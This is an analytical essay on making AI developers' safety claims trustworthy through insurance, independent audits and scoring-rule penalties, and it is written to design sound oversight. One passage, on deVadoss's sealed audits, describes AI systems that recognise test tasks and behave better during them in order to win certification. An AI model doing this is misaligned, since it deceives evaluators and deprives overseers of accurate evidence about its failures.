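Most insurance coverage of AI risks in 2026 is unintentional. Aon, an insurance broker, estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. Insurers did not set a price for that risk, so those policies put no price on safety claims.

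Many insurers want the option to exclude AI from their coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms, introduced three exclusions for injuries, property damage and similar harms from generative AI. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. A filing doesn't mean the insurer will use the exclusion. AIG has said it has no current plans to, and the broker Marsh has told insurers it will steer clients away from any that use one. But where an insurer excludes AI, it treats careful and careless companies alike, so neither gains anything from an accurate safety report.

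Specialist cover exists on a small scale:

| Cover | What it pays for | Highest reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Errors by AI models | $50 million |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Harm from AI agents | $50 million |
| OpenAI's own cover, arranged by Aon | Emerging AI risks | $300 million |

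AIUC's model is close to what Weil has in mind. The company, whose launch Fortune (2025) covered, sells insurance only to customers that pass its safety standard, AIUC-1, and outside testers check those customers every quarter. Armilla sells policies backed by two insurers at Lloyd's of London. In such arrangements, the backers usually bear most of the losses, so the company that does the assessment shares their incentive only if its pay depends on claims.

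According to the Journal article, even a small policy shows that an outsider has assessed a risk and is willing to cover it. The strength of that signal depends on the price. A premium of $500,000 for $50 million of cover implies the insurer expects to pay out less than 1% of the limit in an average year. A premium of $10 million could mean it expects to pay nearly 20%. Customers usually learn only that the developer has insurance. Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, which would give outsiders more information to judge the risk.

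### Harm larger than the policy

In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell showed that a judgment-proof company, one that can't pay all the damages it might owe, has too little reason to take care or to buy insurance. Insurance is less attractive to such a company because part of the premium would cover losses it would never have paid.

Suppose a developer's models have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but under a $1 billion policy the insurer expects to pay only $1 million a year. The premium therefore leaves out 99% of the risk. A precaution that halved the chance of disaster would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but reduce the premium by only about $500,000. If the precaution cost $10 million a year, the developer wouldn't adopt it just to lower the premium.

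A developer's own money may cover some of the gap. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. On paper it could pay for the whole $100 billion disaster, although it had also committed about $450 billion to cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. If a rival with $5 billion caused the same disaster, neither the insurer nor the developer would cover $94 billion of the harm. Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and Anthropic's cash and investments would cover less than 1% of a disaster on that scale.

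Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the risk of such an incident, because it would bankrupt the insurer too, and wants public oversight to deal with that risk.

Weil's main reply is that the same precautions often prevent both ordinary and extreme losses. The kind of weak containment behind the Hugging Face attack, for example, could also lead to something far worse. If the $10 million precaution also prevented $12 million a year in ordinary claims, an insurer that recognized this would lower the premium by enough to pay for the precaution. The reply is weaker for precautions that matter only in a catastrophe, such as safeguards that keep a model from helping with biological weapons,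 because they prevent few ordinary claims.

### Would insurers really check?

Insurers had the same financial reason to examine their customers' cybersecurity, but often did it badly. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers had little data on how often attacks happened or what they cost. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and avoided closer inspections that might have driven customers to a competitor. They set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security often earned no discount. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

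This is the most serious evidence against Weil's proposal, because the insurers lost money on their mistakes and still didn't check well. They at least took those losses soon enough to correct their prices. But if five leading AI developers each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, insurers should expect one about every 200 years, so an insurer that charged half the right price would probably never find out.

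Weil answers that insurers covered satellites before any had been lost and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers need a price at which they are willing to offer coverage, and that price can be high when there is little evidence. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggest using test results in place of missing loss data. They argue that data on past insurance claims would soon be out of date anyway, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months.

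But test results are among the figures that developers inflate. If a higher score lowers the premium, every method of raising scores described in earlier sections becomes more profitable, from extra attempts to a favorable harness. The insurer would have to run the tests itself or pay a tester who answers to it. Even that may not be enough. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers can't evaluate the leading models because of restricted releases such as Mythos and saturated public benchmarks.

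### One failure, thousands of claims

Insurers normally rely on their customers' losses being independent. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 companies $10 million of cover each, and each company has a 1% chance of a full claim each year. The insurer expects ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the claims are independent, $200 million will almost always be enough to pay them. If all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and claim only when it fails, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays $10 billion in about one year in 100 and nothing in the others.

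Trout and colleagues report that three providers' models account for more than 80% of deployments. They recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at these providers for now. This would protect the insurers, but it would also remove from coverage the losses that depend most on whether a leading developer's safety claims are true.

### When developers insure themselves

A large developer can avoid outside scrutiny by setting up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. CSIS notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored this. If the captive underprices the risk, the developer bears the loss, so a developer that can afford such losses still has a reason to be careful. But no outsider risks money on the developer's safety claims, and the premium is itself self-reported.

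Outside insurance covers losses that a rich developer would otherwise have paid, which gives the developer less reason to be careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. Trout, who works at AIUC, favors an insurance mandate limited to catastrophic risks. The mandate would bar pure captives and encourage leading developers to form a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own.

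A post by Trout for the Institute for Law & AI gives one reason for a single insurer to cover many customers. Fireproofing a house also protects its neighbors, and an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from all of that protection. Likewise, a mutual insurer owned by AI developers could pay for safety research that none of them would fund alone. However, it would answer to the same companies whose reports it had to check.

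### Higher limits and government backstops

Raising the required cover from $1 billion to $10 billion would increase the priced share of the $100 billion disaster from 1% to 10%, but nobody sells such policies. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Trout and colleagues think limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if insurers pool their incident data and agree on standards. Weil argues that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford its premium, the system is working. That holds if the premium reflects the developer's own risk, but requiring cover that nobody sells would stop careful and reckless developers alike.

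Nuclear power offers a model for covering larger losses. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, each operator buys private insurance, all operators contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds it, and the government provides a backstop beyond that. By CSIS's account, Trout and colleagues sketch an AI version with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. With a $20 billion pool, the insurance and the pool would together cover about a fifth of the $100 billion disaster. If five developers shared the pool equally, the one at fault would pay $4 billion and its rivals would together pay $16 billion. Each developer would have a reason to examine the others' safety reports, though one that lied in its own report would bear only a small part of the harm.

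A government backstop for the rest would help victims, but it would improve safety reports only if its price depended on risk. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues regard the US terrorism insurance backstop as a subsidy in practice and cite evidence that it made policyholders less careful. To charge AI developers by risk, the government would have to judge how safe each developer's models are, which is the job Weil wanted to give to insurers.

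Weil also proposes punitive damages for near misses. If near misses happened ten times as often as the $100 billion disaster, damages of $10 billion per near miss would restore the full expected cost of $100 million a year. A company with Anthropic's cash could pay those damages.

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) recommends catastrophe bonds, which would let investors take on some of the extreme risk. Buyers of these bonds earn extra interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. A $1 billion bond would pay for only 1% of the $100 billion disaster, but its market price would be visible, unlike a private insurance premium. If investors demanded 3% in extra interest on one developer's bond and 1% on another's, outsiders would have some evidence that investors considered the first developer more dangerous. Investors would still rely on much the same test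 results as everyone else, and because such disasters are rare, they might wait a very long time to learn whether they had been right.

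## Who pays the auditor

Unlike an insurer, an auditor usually loses nothing by believing a false safety report, and is often paid by the company whose report it checks. The same problem exists in finance, food safety and many other fields. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best field evidence on how to solve it, from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India.

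### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced a yearly audit for plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke, and send a report to the state's pollution regulator.

Plants could shop for a lenient auditor even though the rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor that filed inaccurate reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average (roughly $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement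 and gave them little more than a formal review.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, 240 plants kept the old rules and 233, chosen at random, followed new ones:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
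- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning. They tested for the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers scored accuracy by taking the gap between the auditor's reading and the college's for each of nine pollutants, dividing it by the normal variation in that pollutant, and averaging the results. Random errors tend to cancel in the average, but consistent underreporting does not. The score therefore separates dishonest auditors from unlucky ones better than any single reading could, as the audit condition in the first section requires.

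Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at plants under the old rules. In 29% of audits at these plants, auditors had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than much lower readings would have. Under the new rules, the rate of false compliance reports was 23 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 80%.

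Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firms reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties, which include cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so an honest report put those plants at the greatest risk.

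### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed. Every plant under the new rules got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. The main comparison between the two groups of auditors took place after accuracy pay had begun, so it measures the combined effect of all four parts.

Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that accuracy pay had a separate effect, but the evidence doesn't come from random variation. Accuracy pay started everywhere in the second year, so auditors' growing familiarity with the scheme might explain part of the change.

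The amounts suggest that accuracy pay was not enough by itself. Collecting and analyzing samples cost an auditor about 20,000 rupees per plant, while dropping from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter cost only 17,500. An auditor who cared only about that year's income would still have saved money by inventing the readings. Auditors probably also wanted to keep their certificates and their place in the scheme, which they risked losing if the repeat measurements exposed invented readings.

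The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the old average, but doing the work properly, including travel, cost about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, so the higher fee alone does not explain the auditors' honesty.

The parts arguably depend on one another. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win work, despite the checks. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements has a reason to skip them, however it got the job.

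### What AI auditors would need

Leading AI developers currently choose their outside reviewers and negotiate separate terms with each one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose regular audits in which independent experts use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. They set out eight principles:

1. Audits should cover misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.
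2. Auditors should examine the whole company, including how it uses models that it hasn't released.
3. Each audit should state how much confidence its conclusions deserve.
4. Auditors need secure access to material such as model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates compute, and staff.
5. Auditors must be independent and expert.
6. Conclusions should expire when the assumptions behind them stop holding, which can happen within days or weeks.
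7. Auditors should be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming the company's.
8. Audit reports should follow a standard structure, with redacted versions for the public where necessary.

For the third principle, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1, the best of current practice, is an audit of a particular system over a limited period, and it relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and covers risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for leading AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-4, auditors would verify claims continuously and could rule out any significant deception. Nobody can yet perform an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

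The levels could discourage inflated reports. A company that advertises an audit without saying what the auditor saw gets more credit than the audit deserves. An AAL-1 label would show readers that the auditor accepted much of what the company said without verifying it.

To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends that they disclose their financial ties to developers, that people wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Gujarat's old rules included similar safeguards, such as certification and a limit on how long an auditor could serve one plant, but these failed while the plants controlled the fee. The paper's urgent call to explore other ways of paying auditors may therefore matter more than the other safeguards. Several of its authors work for organizations that evaluate AI developers, including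 METR and Apollo Research, so they know the practical problems well but also have an interest in greater demand for audits.

### METR's access to Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees nearly the same access as its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, evaluators see the material and publish their evidence and conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares this to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank doesn't choose its examiners, and they can call on a regulator's legal powers.

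According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people from METR have Anthropic hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

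Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. An intermediate tier allows publication without approval but offers less access than METR has.

METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no money from the companies for this work, although they have provided access and free use of their models. Donors pay its costs, and in August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic therefore can't reward a lenient report with a higher fee, but it does control access to its unreleased models, which METR needs to evaluate them. A developer can decline to invite an evaluator back, just as a Gujarat plant could replace an auditor that reported honestly. Relying on donations also has a drawback,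 since donors may find alarming results more interesting than reassuring ones.

Anthropic has a different arrangement with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business will test models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has an interest in their trusting the technology. Anthropic concedes in the announcement that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. If Anthropic put its $200 million a year into a pool that a regulator controlled, it could pay for evaluators that Anthropic couldn't choose or dismiss.

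### What redactions leave for the reader

Readers may have to take much of a separate METR project on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had invited METR to study internal data and interview staff, under an agreement that predated the six employees' access. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports the main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

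That agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that material had been redacted and how much its findings depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have helped other developers speed up too (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

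It isn't clear which result Anthropic would have preferred. The company was about to go public, and rapid progress might attract investors, but its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down. Readers now rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, because METR doesn't sell Anthropic's models or shares, but nobody outside the two organizations can repeat the analysis.

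Earlier agreements gave companies more control. Participants in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw without public notice until they approved the use of their non-public information. A company that disliked the emerging findings could have left without readers knowing. Private testing on Chatbot Arena allowed the same kind of selection.

OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed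 the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Each of the four evaluators examines a different subject, so OpenAI gets broader scrutiny but not the repeat measurements that made Gujarat's auditors report more truthfully.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

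| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Check on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Certification |
| Gujarat, new rules | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Repeat measurement of 20% of readings, and later pay for accuracy |
| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | The developer, under terms meant to prevent shopping | Undecided | Outside oversight of auditors |
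| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, with equipment and access from Anthropic | METR's reputation |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer | Licensing |

The FRONTIER Act resembles Gujarat's old rules in how auditors are chosen and paid. Licensing could still work better than certification did there if the licensing body regularly repeated the auditors' tests and withdrew licenses from auditors who had missed serious problems. The experiment doesn't show whether that would be enough, because it didn't test repeat measurements while the plants were still paying their auditors.

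### How often to audit each kind of report

Audits cost money, so an authority has to decide which reports to check. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem for benefits and credit, where applicants may misstate their circumstances. In the model, the authority announces in advance how often it will audit each kind of report, applicants then choose what to claim, and an audit always exposes a lie.

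Let pay(k) be what a report of type k earns, pen(k) the penalty if an audit shows it to be false, and p the chance of an audit. A false report of type k then earns, on average,

pay(k) − p × pen(k).

To reduce this to some value u, the authority has to audit reports of type k at the rate

p = (pay(k) − u) / pen(k).

To make everyone report honestly, the authority sets u at what the lowest report earns and audits slightly more often than the formula requires. Reports that earn more must be audited more often, while a larger penalty allows less frequent audits. The lowest report needs no audits, since nobody gains by falsely making it.

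Suppose ten AI developers report their safety as basic, good or excellent. The reports earn $10 million, $30 million and $60 million, and the penalty for a false one is $100 million. The authority needs these rates:

| Report | Gain over an honest "basic" | Audit rate | Honest developers | Expected audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 0% | 5 | 0 |
| Good | $20 million | 20% | 3 | 0.6 |
| Excellent | $50 million | 50% | 2 | 1.0 |

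At these rates, the authority performs 1.6 audits on average. With a single rate for everyone, it would need 50%, or five audits. At a uniform rate of 20%, eight of the ten developers would lie, because falsely reporting "excellent" would earn them $60 million − 20% × $100 million = $40 million, more than honestly reporting "basic" or "good".

When audits are expensive, the authority may prefer to tolerate some lies. In the example, it could almost stop checking "good" reports and audit slightly more than 30% of "excellent" ones. The number of audits would fall to about 0.6, but all five basic developers would claim to be good. Das and colleagues prove that lying always follows this pattern, with everyone below some cutoff lying and everyone above it telling the truth. A benefits office may accept a few false claims to save on audits, but the same saving is riskier for AI safety because the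 developers who lie are the least safe ones.

Auditing at just below the rate needed to deter lying can waste nearly all the effort. In an example from the paper, half the applicants are low types and half are high types. A low report earns 1, a high report earns 2, and the penalty for a false high report is 4, so the rate needed is (2 − 1)/4, or 25%. Just above 25%, everyone is honest and the authority gains about 1.9 per applicant after paying for the audits. Just below it, all the low types lie and the gain falls to about 0.25. At exactly 25%, a low type earns the same whether or not it lies, and in the model it then does whatever is worse for the authority. The authority must therefore stay above 25%, but it can always save a little by moving closer, so there is no optimal rate.

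The same logic suggests that Gujarat could have improved on its uniform 20% checking rate. No plant gained by having its auditor report pollution above the legal limit, so checkers looking for false compliance could have focused their visits on readings below it.

Two of the model's assumptions wouldn't hold for AI audits. The first is that each applicant is too small to affect the overall mix of reports, which isn't true of a handful of leading developers. The second is that audits never miss a lie. If an audit caught only 60% of false "excellent" reports, the authority would have to audit 83% of all "excellent" reports instead of 50%. If it caught only 40%, the required rate would be 125%, so even auditing every report wouldn't deter lying without a heavier penalty or a better test.

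### Why AI safety is harder to remeasure than smoke

Gujarat's repeat measurements worked because auditors and colleges followed the same standard procedure, so a persistent gap between their readings was evidence of false reporting. There is no agreed way to measure AI safety, so two honest teams can test the same model and get very different scores, as happened with Meta's hacking tests. If an authority cut auditors' pay whenever a second team disagreed with them, it would often punish honest work, and auditors might learn to guess what the second team would report.

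Some of METR's conclusions can't be checked by repeating a single measurement. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Other audit tasks are easier to repeat. A second team could rerun a fixed benchmark with the same harness, recount chip-hours, or try again to get past a monitoring system in which the first team had found no weakness. Samples of a model's behavior in live use could also serve as a second measurement.

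A 20% check would also reveal less about AI evaluators, because they do fewer audits. A Gujarat audit team at its limit of 15 plants, with nine pollutants to measure at each, would take 135 readings in a season. Checking 20% of them would give 27 comparisons, enough to reveal a habit of low readings. If an AI evaluator completed five assessments a year, the same check would repeat only one, and a single disagreement could easily be chance. The authority would have to repeat parts of every assessment instead.

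Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. The researchers in Gujarat had more interested auditors than they needed, but AI has few qualified ones, and Brundage and colleagues list rapid growth in the number of AI auditors as one of the conditions for their plan. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. With so few evaluators, a developer would soon be assigned the same one again, and an evaluator that offended one developer might worry about its access to the others. A central authority could reduce that worry by guaranteeing evaluators access regardless of what they had published.

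Finally, Gujarat's plants had a legal limit to meet and a regulator that punished them for breaking it. Honest audits reduced pollution because they gave the regulator figures it could use to enforce that limit. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets a developer define its own risk thresholds, so an auditor can verify that the developer kept to those thresholds without showing that its models are safe.

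## Penalties calculated from later outcomes

An audit deters lying only if somebody can decide that a report was false. Some designs avoid that decision by having the developer state something that later events will test. A formula then calculates the penalty by comparing the statement with what happened. These designs come closest to a self-deterring report, but so far they exist almost entirely in proofs and simulations.

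### Scoring a stated probability

A seemingly natural payment formula can reward overconfidence, as an example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) shows. A forecaster believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of being sunny, a 20% chance of being cloudy and a 10% chance of being rainy. The forecaster is paid an amount equal to the probability it gave to the weather that occurs. On average, an honest forecast earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54, but a forecast of certain sunshine earns 0.7.

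Glenn Brier's quadratic rule of 1950, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reviews along with later ones, removes this reward. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the forecaster owes

λ × (stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is a weight that sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a developer privately believes there is a 20% chance that outsiders will break a new safeguard within a month, and λ is $100 million. Its possible statements cost it the following, in millions of dollars:

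| Stated chance | Owed if the safeguard breaks | Owed if it holds | Average, given a true chance of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.25 | 0.25 | 18.25 |
| 20% | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| 35% | 42.25 | 12.25 | 18.25 |

In general, a developer that believes p and states q expects to owe λ × [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)]. Its statement affects only the first term, which is zero when the developer is honest (q = p) and positive otherwise. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) calls a rule proper if honesty gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a higher one. The quadratic rule is therefore strictly proper.

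The guarantee assumes that the developer cares only about the score. If the developer also earns $200,000 in sales for each point it takes off the stated risk, it does best to state 10%, which brings in $2 million and adds only $1 million to the expected penalty. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies experts with a stake in the decision their forecast will influence. A decision-maker who knows the stake exactly can add payments that cancel it. In the example, a fee of $200,000 for each point taken off the stated risk would restore honesty. If the true gain were $240,000 a point, the remaining $40,000 would still lead the developer to understate the risk by two points.

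*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) finds that adding an approval threshold to a scoring rule can lead to dishonest reporting, because the reporter wants to be approved as well as to score well.

### Declaring what a system will face

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, applies the quadratic rule to a statement that many companies could make now. A deployer, meaning a company that puts an AI system to use, declares what mix of tasks the system will face. An auditor draws test tasks from the declared mix and certifies the system if it fails rarely enough. The deployer can therefore make the test easier by declaring an easier mix. Later a regulator compares the declaration with the system's real traffic and charges a penalty.

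Suppose a system fails on 1% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and its users send equal numbers of each. It really fails 5.5% of the time, but certification requires a rate under 3%. If the deployer declares a hard share of h, the audit will find a failure rate of

1% + 9% × h.

To get under 3%, the deployer has to declare a hard share below about 22% instead of the true 50%.

With two kinds of task, the quadratic rule adds up the squared errors in both declared shares. The lie understates the hard share by 0.278 and overstates the easy share by the same amount, so it raises the deployer's expected penalty by 2 × 0.278² ≈ 0.154 times the penalty weight λ. The lie is unprofitable once 0.154λ exceeds the value of the certificate, which happens when λ is about 6.5 times that value. For a certificate worth $10 million, λ must exceed about $65 million.

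In this form, the rule is also expensive for honest deployers. A deployer can't predict each task, so even declaring the true mix gets an average score of 0.5. At a weight of $65 million, an honest deployer would owe $32.5 million for a certificate worth $10 million. The regulator could instead charge only for the squared gap between the declared shares and the shares it observes in the traffic. This subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on the declaration, so the incentive stays the same, and after thousands of tasks an honest deployer would owe almost nothing.

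The regulator also needs to see the traffic, and deVadoss suggests relying on businesses that can already see it, such as cloud platforms and app stores. Someone also has to sort the tasks by difficulty. A deployer that did this itself could label hard tasks as easy, much as a developer can relabel ordinary work as safety research.

### Why small lies still pay

In the calculation above, the chance of passing certification jumps from zero at 3.1% to certainty at 2.9%. A real audit tests a limited number of tasks, so the result depends partly on luck, and the chance of passing rises smoothly as the declared mix gets easier. deVadoss proves that under these conditions some small lie is profitable however large the penalty weight is.

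Suppose that, near the truth, each percentage point the deployer moves from hard to easy raises its chance of passing by two points. If the certificate is worth $10 million, each point moved gains the deployer $200,000. If the penalty's weight is $100 million, the first false point adds $20,000 to the expected penalty. The deployer does best with a five-point lie, which gains $1 million and costs $500,000. Raising the weight to $1 billion shrinks the best lie to half a point but doesn't eliminate it, as in the b/k model of exaggeration.

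What the regulator gets is a limit on how much failure a certificate can hide. deVadoss shows that the real failure rate exceeds the declared one by at most

½ × (highest rate − lowest rate) × √(C × V/λ),

where the rates are those for the different kinds of task, C is the number of kinds and V is the value of the certificate. In the example, a weight of ten times V limits the hidden failure to about two percentage points. Halving this limit takes four times the weight, though with a smoothly rising chance of passing the lie itself shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to the increase in the weight. The five-point lie hides less than half a point of failure.

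deVadoss simulated 500 deployments with eight kinds of task each, a 5% failure limit and audits of 400 tasks. In 421 of them the true failure rate was above the limit. The last column gives the average chance that one of these got a certificate anyway:

| Penalty weight, as a multiple of the certificate's value | Deployers that declared the true mix | Chance of a certificate despite too many failures |
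|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 46% |
| 1 | 38% | 34% |
| 2 | 62% | 15% |
| 5 | 82% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 88% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 91% | 0.2% |

Honest declarations would also have given 0.2%, so a weight of ten removed nearly all the harm even though one deployer in eight still lied. The simulated deployers could choose only from a fixed list of lies that left out the smallest ones, so the high rates of honesty don't contradict the proof. A weight of 1.33 was enough to make the truth the best choice available in half the deployments, but one deployment needed 939.

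deVadoss used only synthetic data, tested no real AI system or company, and designed the simulations after drafting the proofs. The simulations therefore show how large the effects would be if the assumptions held.

### Hiding the test among real tasks

An honest declaration doesn't help if the system can recognize a test and behave better during it. deVadoss proposes a sealed audit to address this. Before the tasks arrive, the auditor secretly picks a random set of task numbers and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list, which works like the hashes Anthropic published for the flaws that Mythos found. The system handles every task without knowing which ones will be judged. Afterwards the auditor reveals the list, and someone independent judges the results of those tasks.

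The simulation tested a system with a true failure rate of 6% against the 5% limit. When the system recognized every test task and cut its failures on them by 60%, it got a certificate 74% of the time. When it recognized half of them, it got one 9% of the time. It passed the sealed audit only 0.2% of the time.

The hidden sample can also give evaluators a reason to report honestly. An evaluator states the system's failure rate and receives a quadratic penalty based on the sealed results, so it does best by stating the rate in real use. If the penalty were based on tests that the system could recognize, the evaluator would do best by stating the lower failure rate from those tests.

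deVadoss leaves two attacks unanswered. A deployer that controls the judging can still corrupt the results. And a system can change its own traffic: if it handles hard tasks badly, users may stop sending them, and the deployer would then pay for a change in the mix that it didn't declare but may have caused.

A deployer can also reapply until it gets lucky, as with the best-of-27 problem on Chatbot Arena. deVadoss simulated sequences of 24 applications in which 30% of the systems had a failure rate exactly at the limit, which counts as too high. With the same 5% error allowance each time, 23% of the sequences included at least one false certificate. Halving the allowance with every application reduced this to 1%, but it also reduced how often acceptable systems got a certificate, from 94% to 21%.

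### Licences that lose money for bad providers

A market entry fee can work like a penalty if the provider's later earnings depend on the evidence. The idea comes from drug regulation. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes a trial that costs $10 million for a drug that would earn $1 billion if approved. If 5% of worthless drugs pass by luck, a company that knows its drug is worthless still expects $50 million in revenue, or $40 million in profit after paying for the trial. A pass-or-fail test with such a large reward therefore gives companies a reason to submit drugs they know are worthless, which the test is meant to prevent.

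*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single prize with a menu of licences that each pay more when the evidence is better. The regulator designs every licence so that a company with a worthless product expects to earn no more than the cost of the trial, and so has no financial reason to take part. Companies must choose a licence before they generate any data, because otherwise they could pick the one that paid most for a lucky result.

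*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI. A provider pays a fee to enter, and its licence sets the most it may charge for its service, based on the test evidence and up to a cap. The licences must be designed so that a provider that breaks the rule cannot expect to earn back its fee from any of them, while every provider that meets the rule can expect a profit from at least one.

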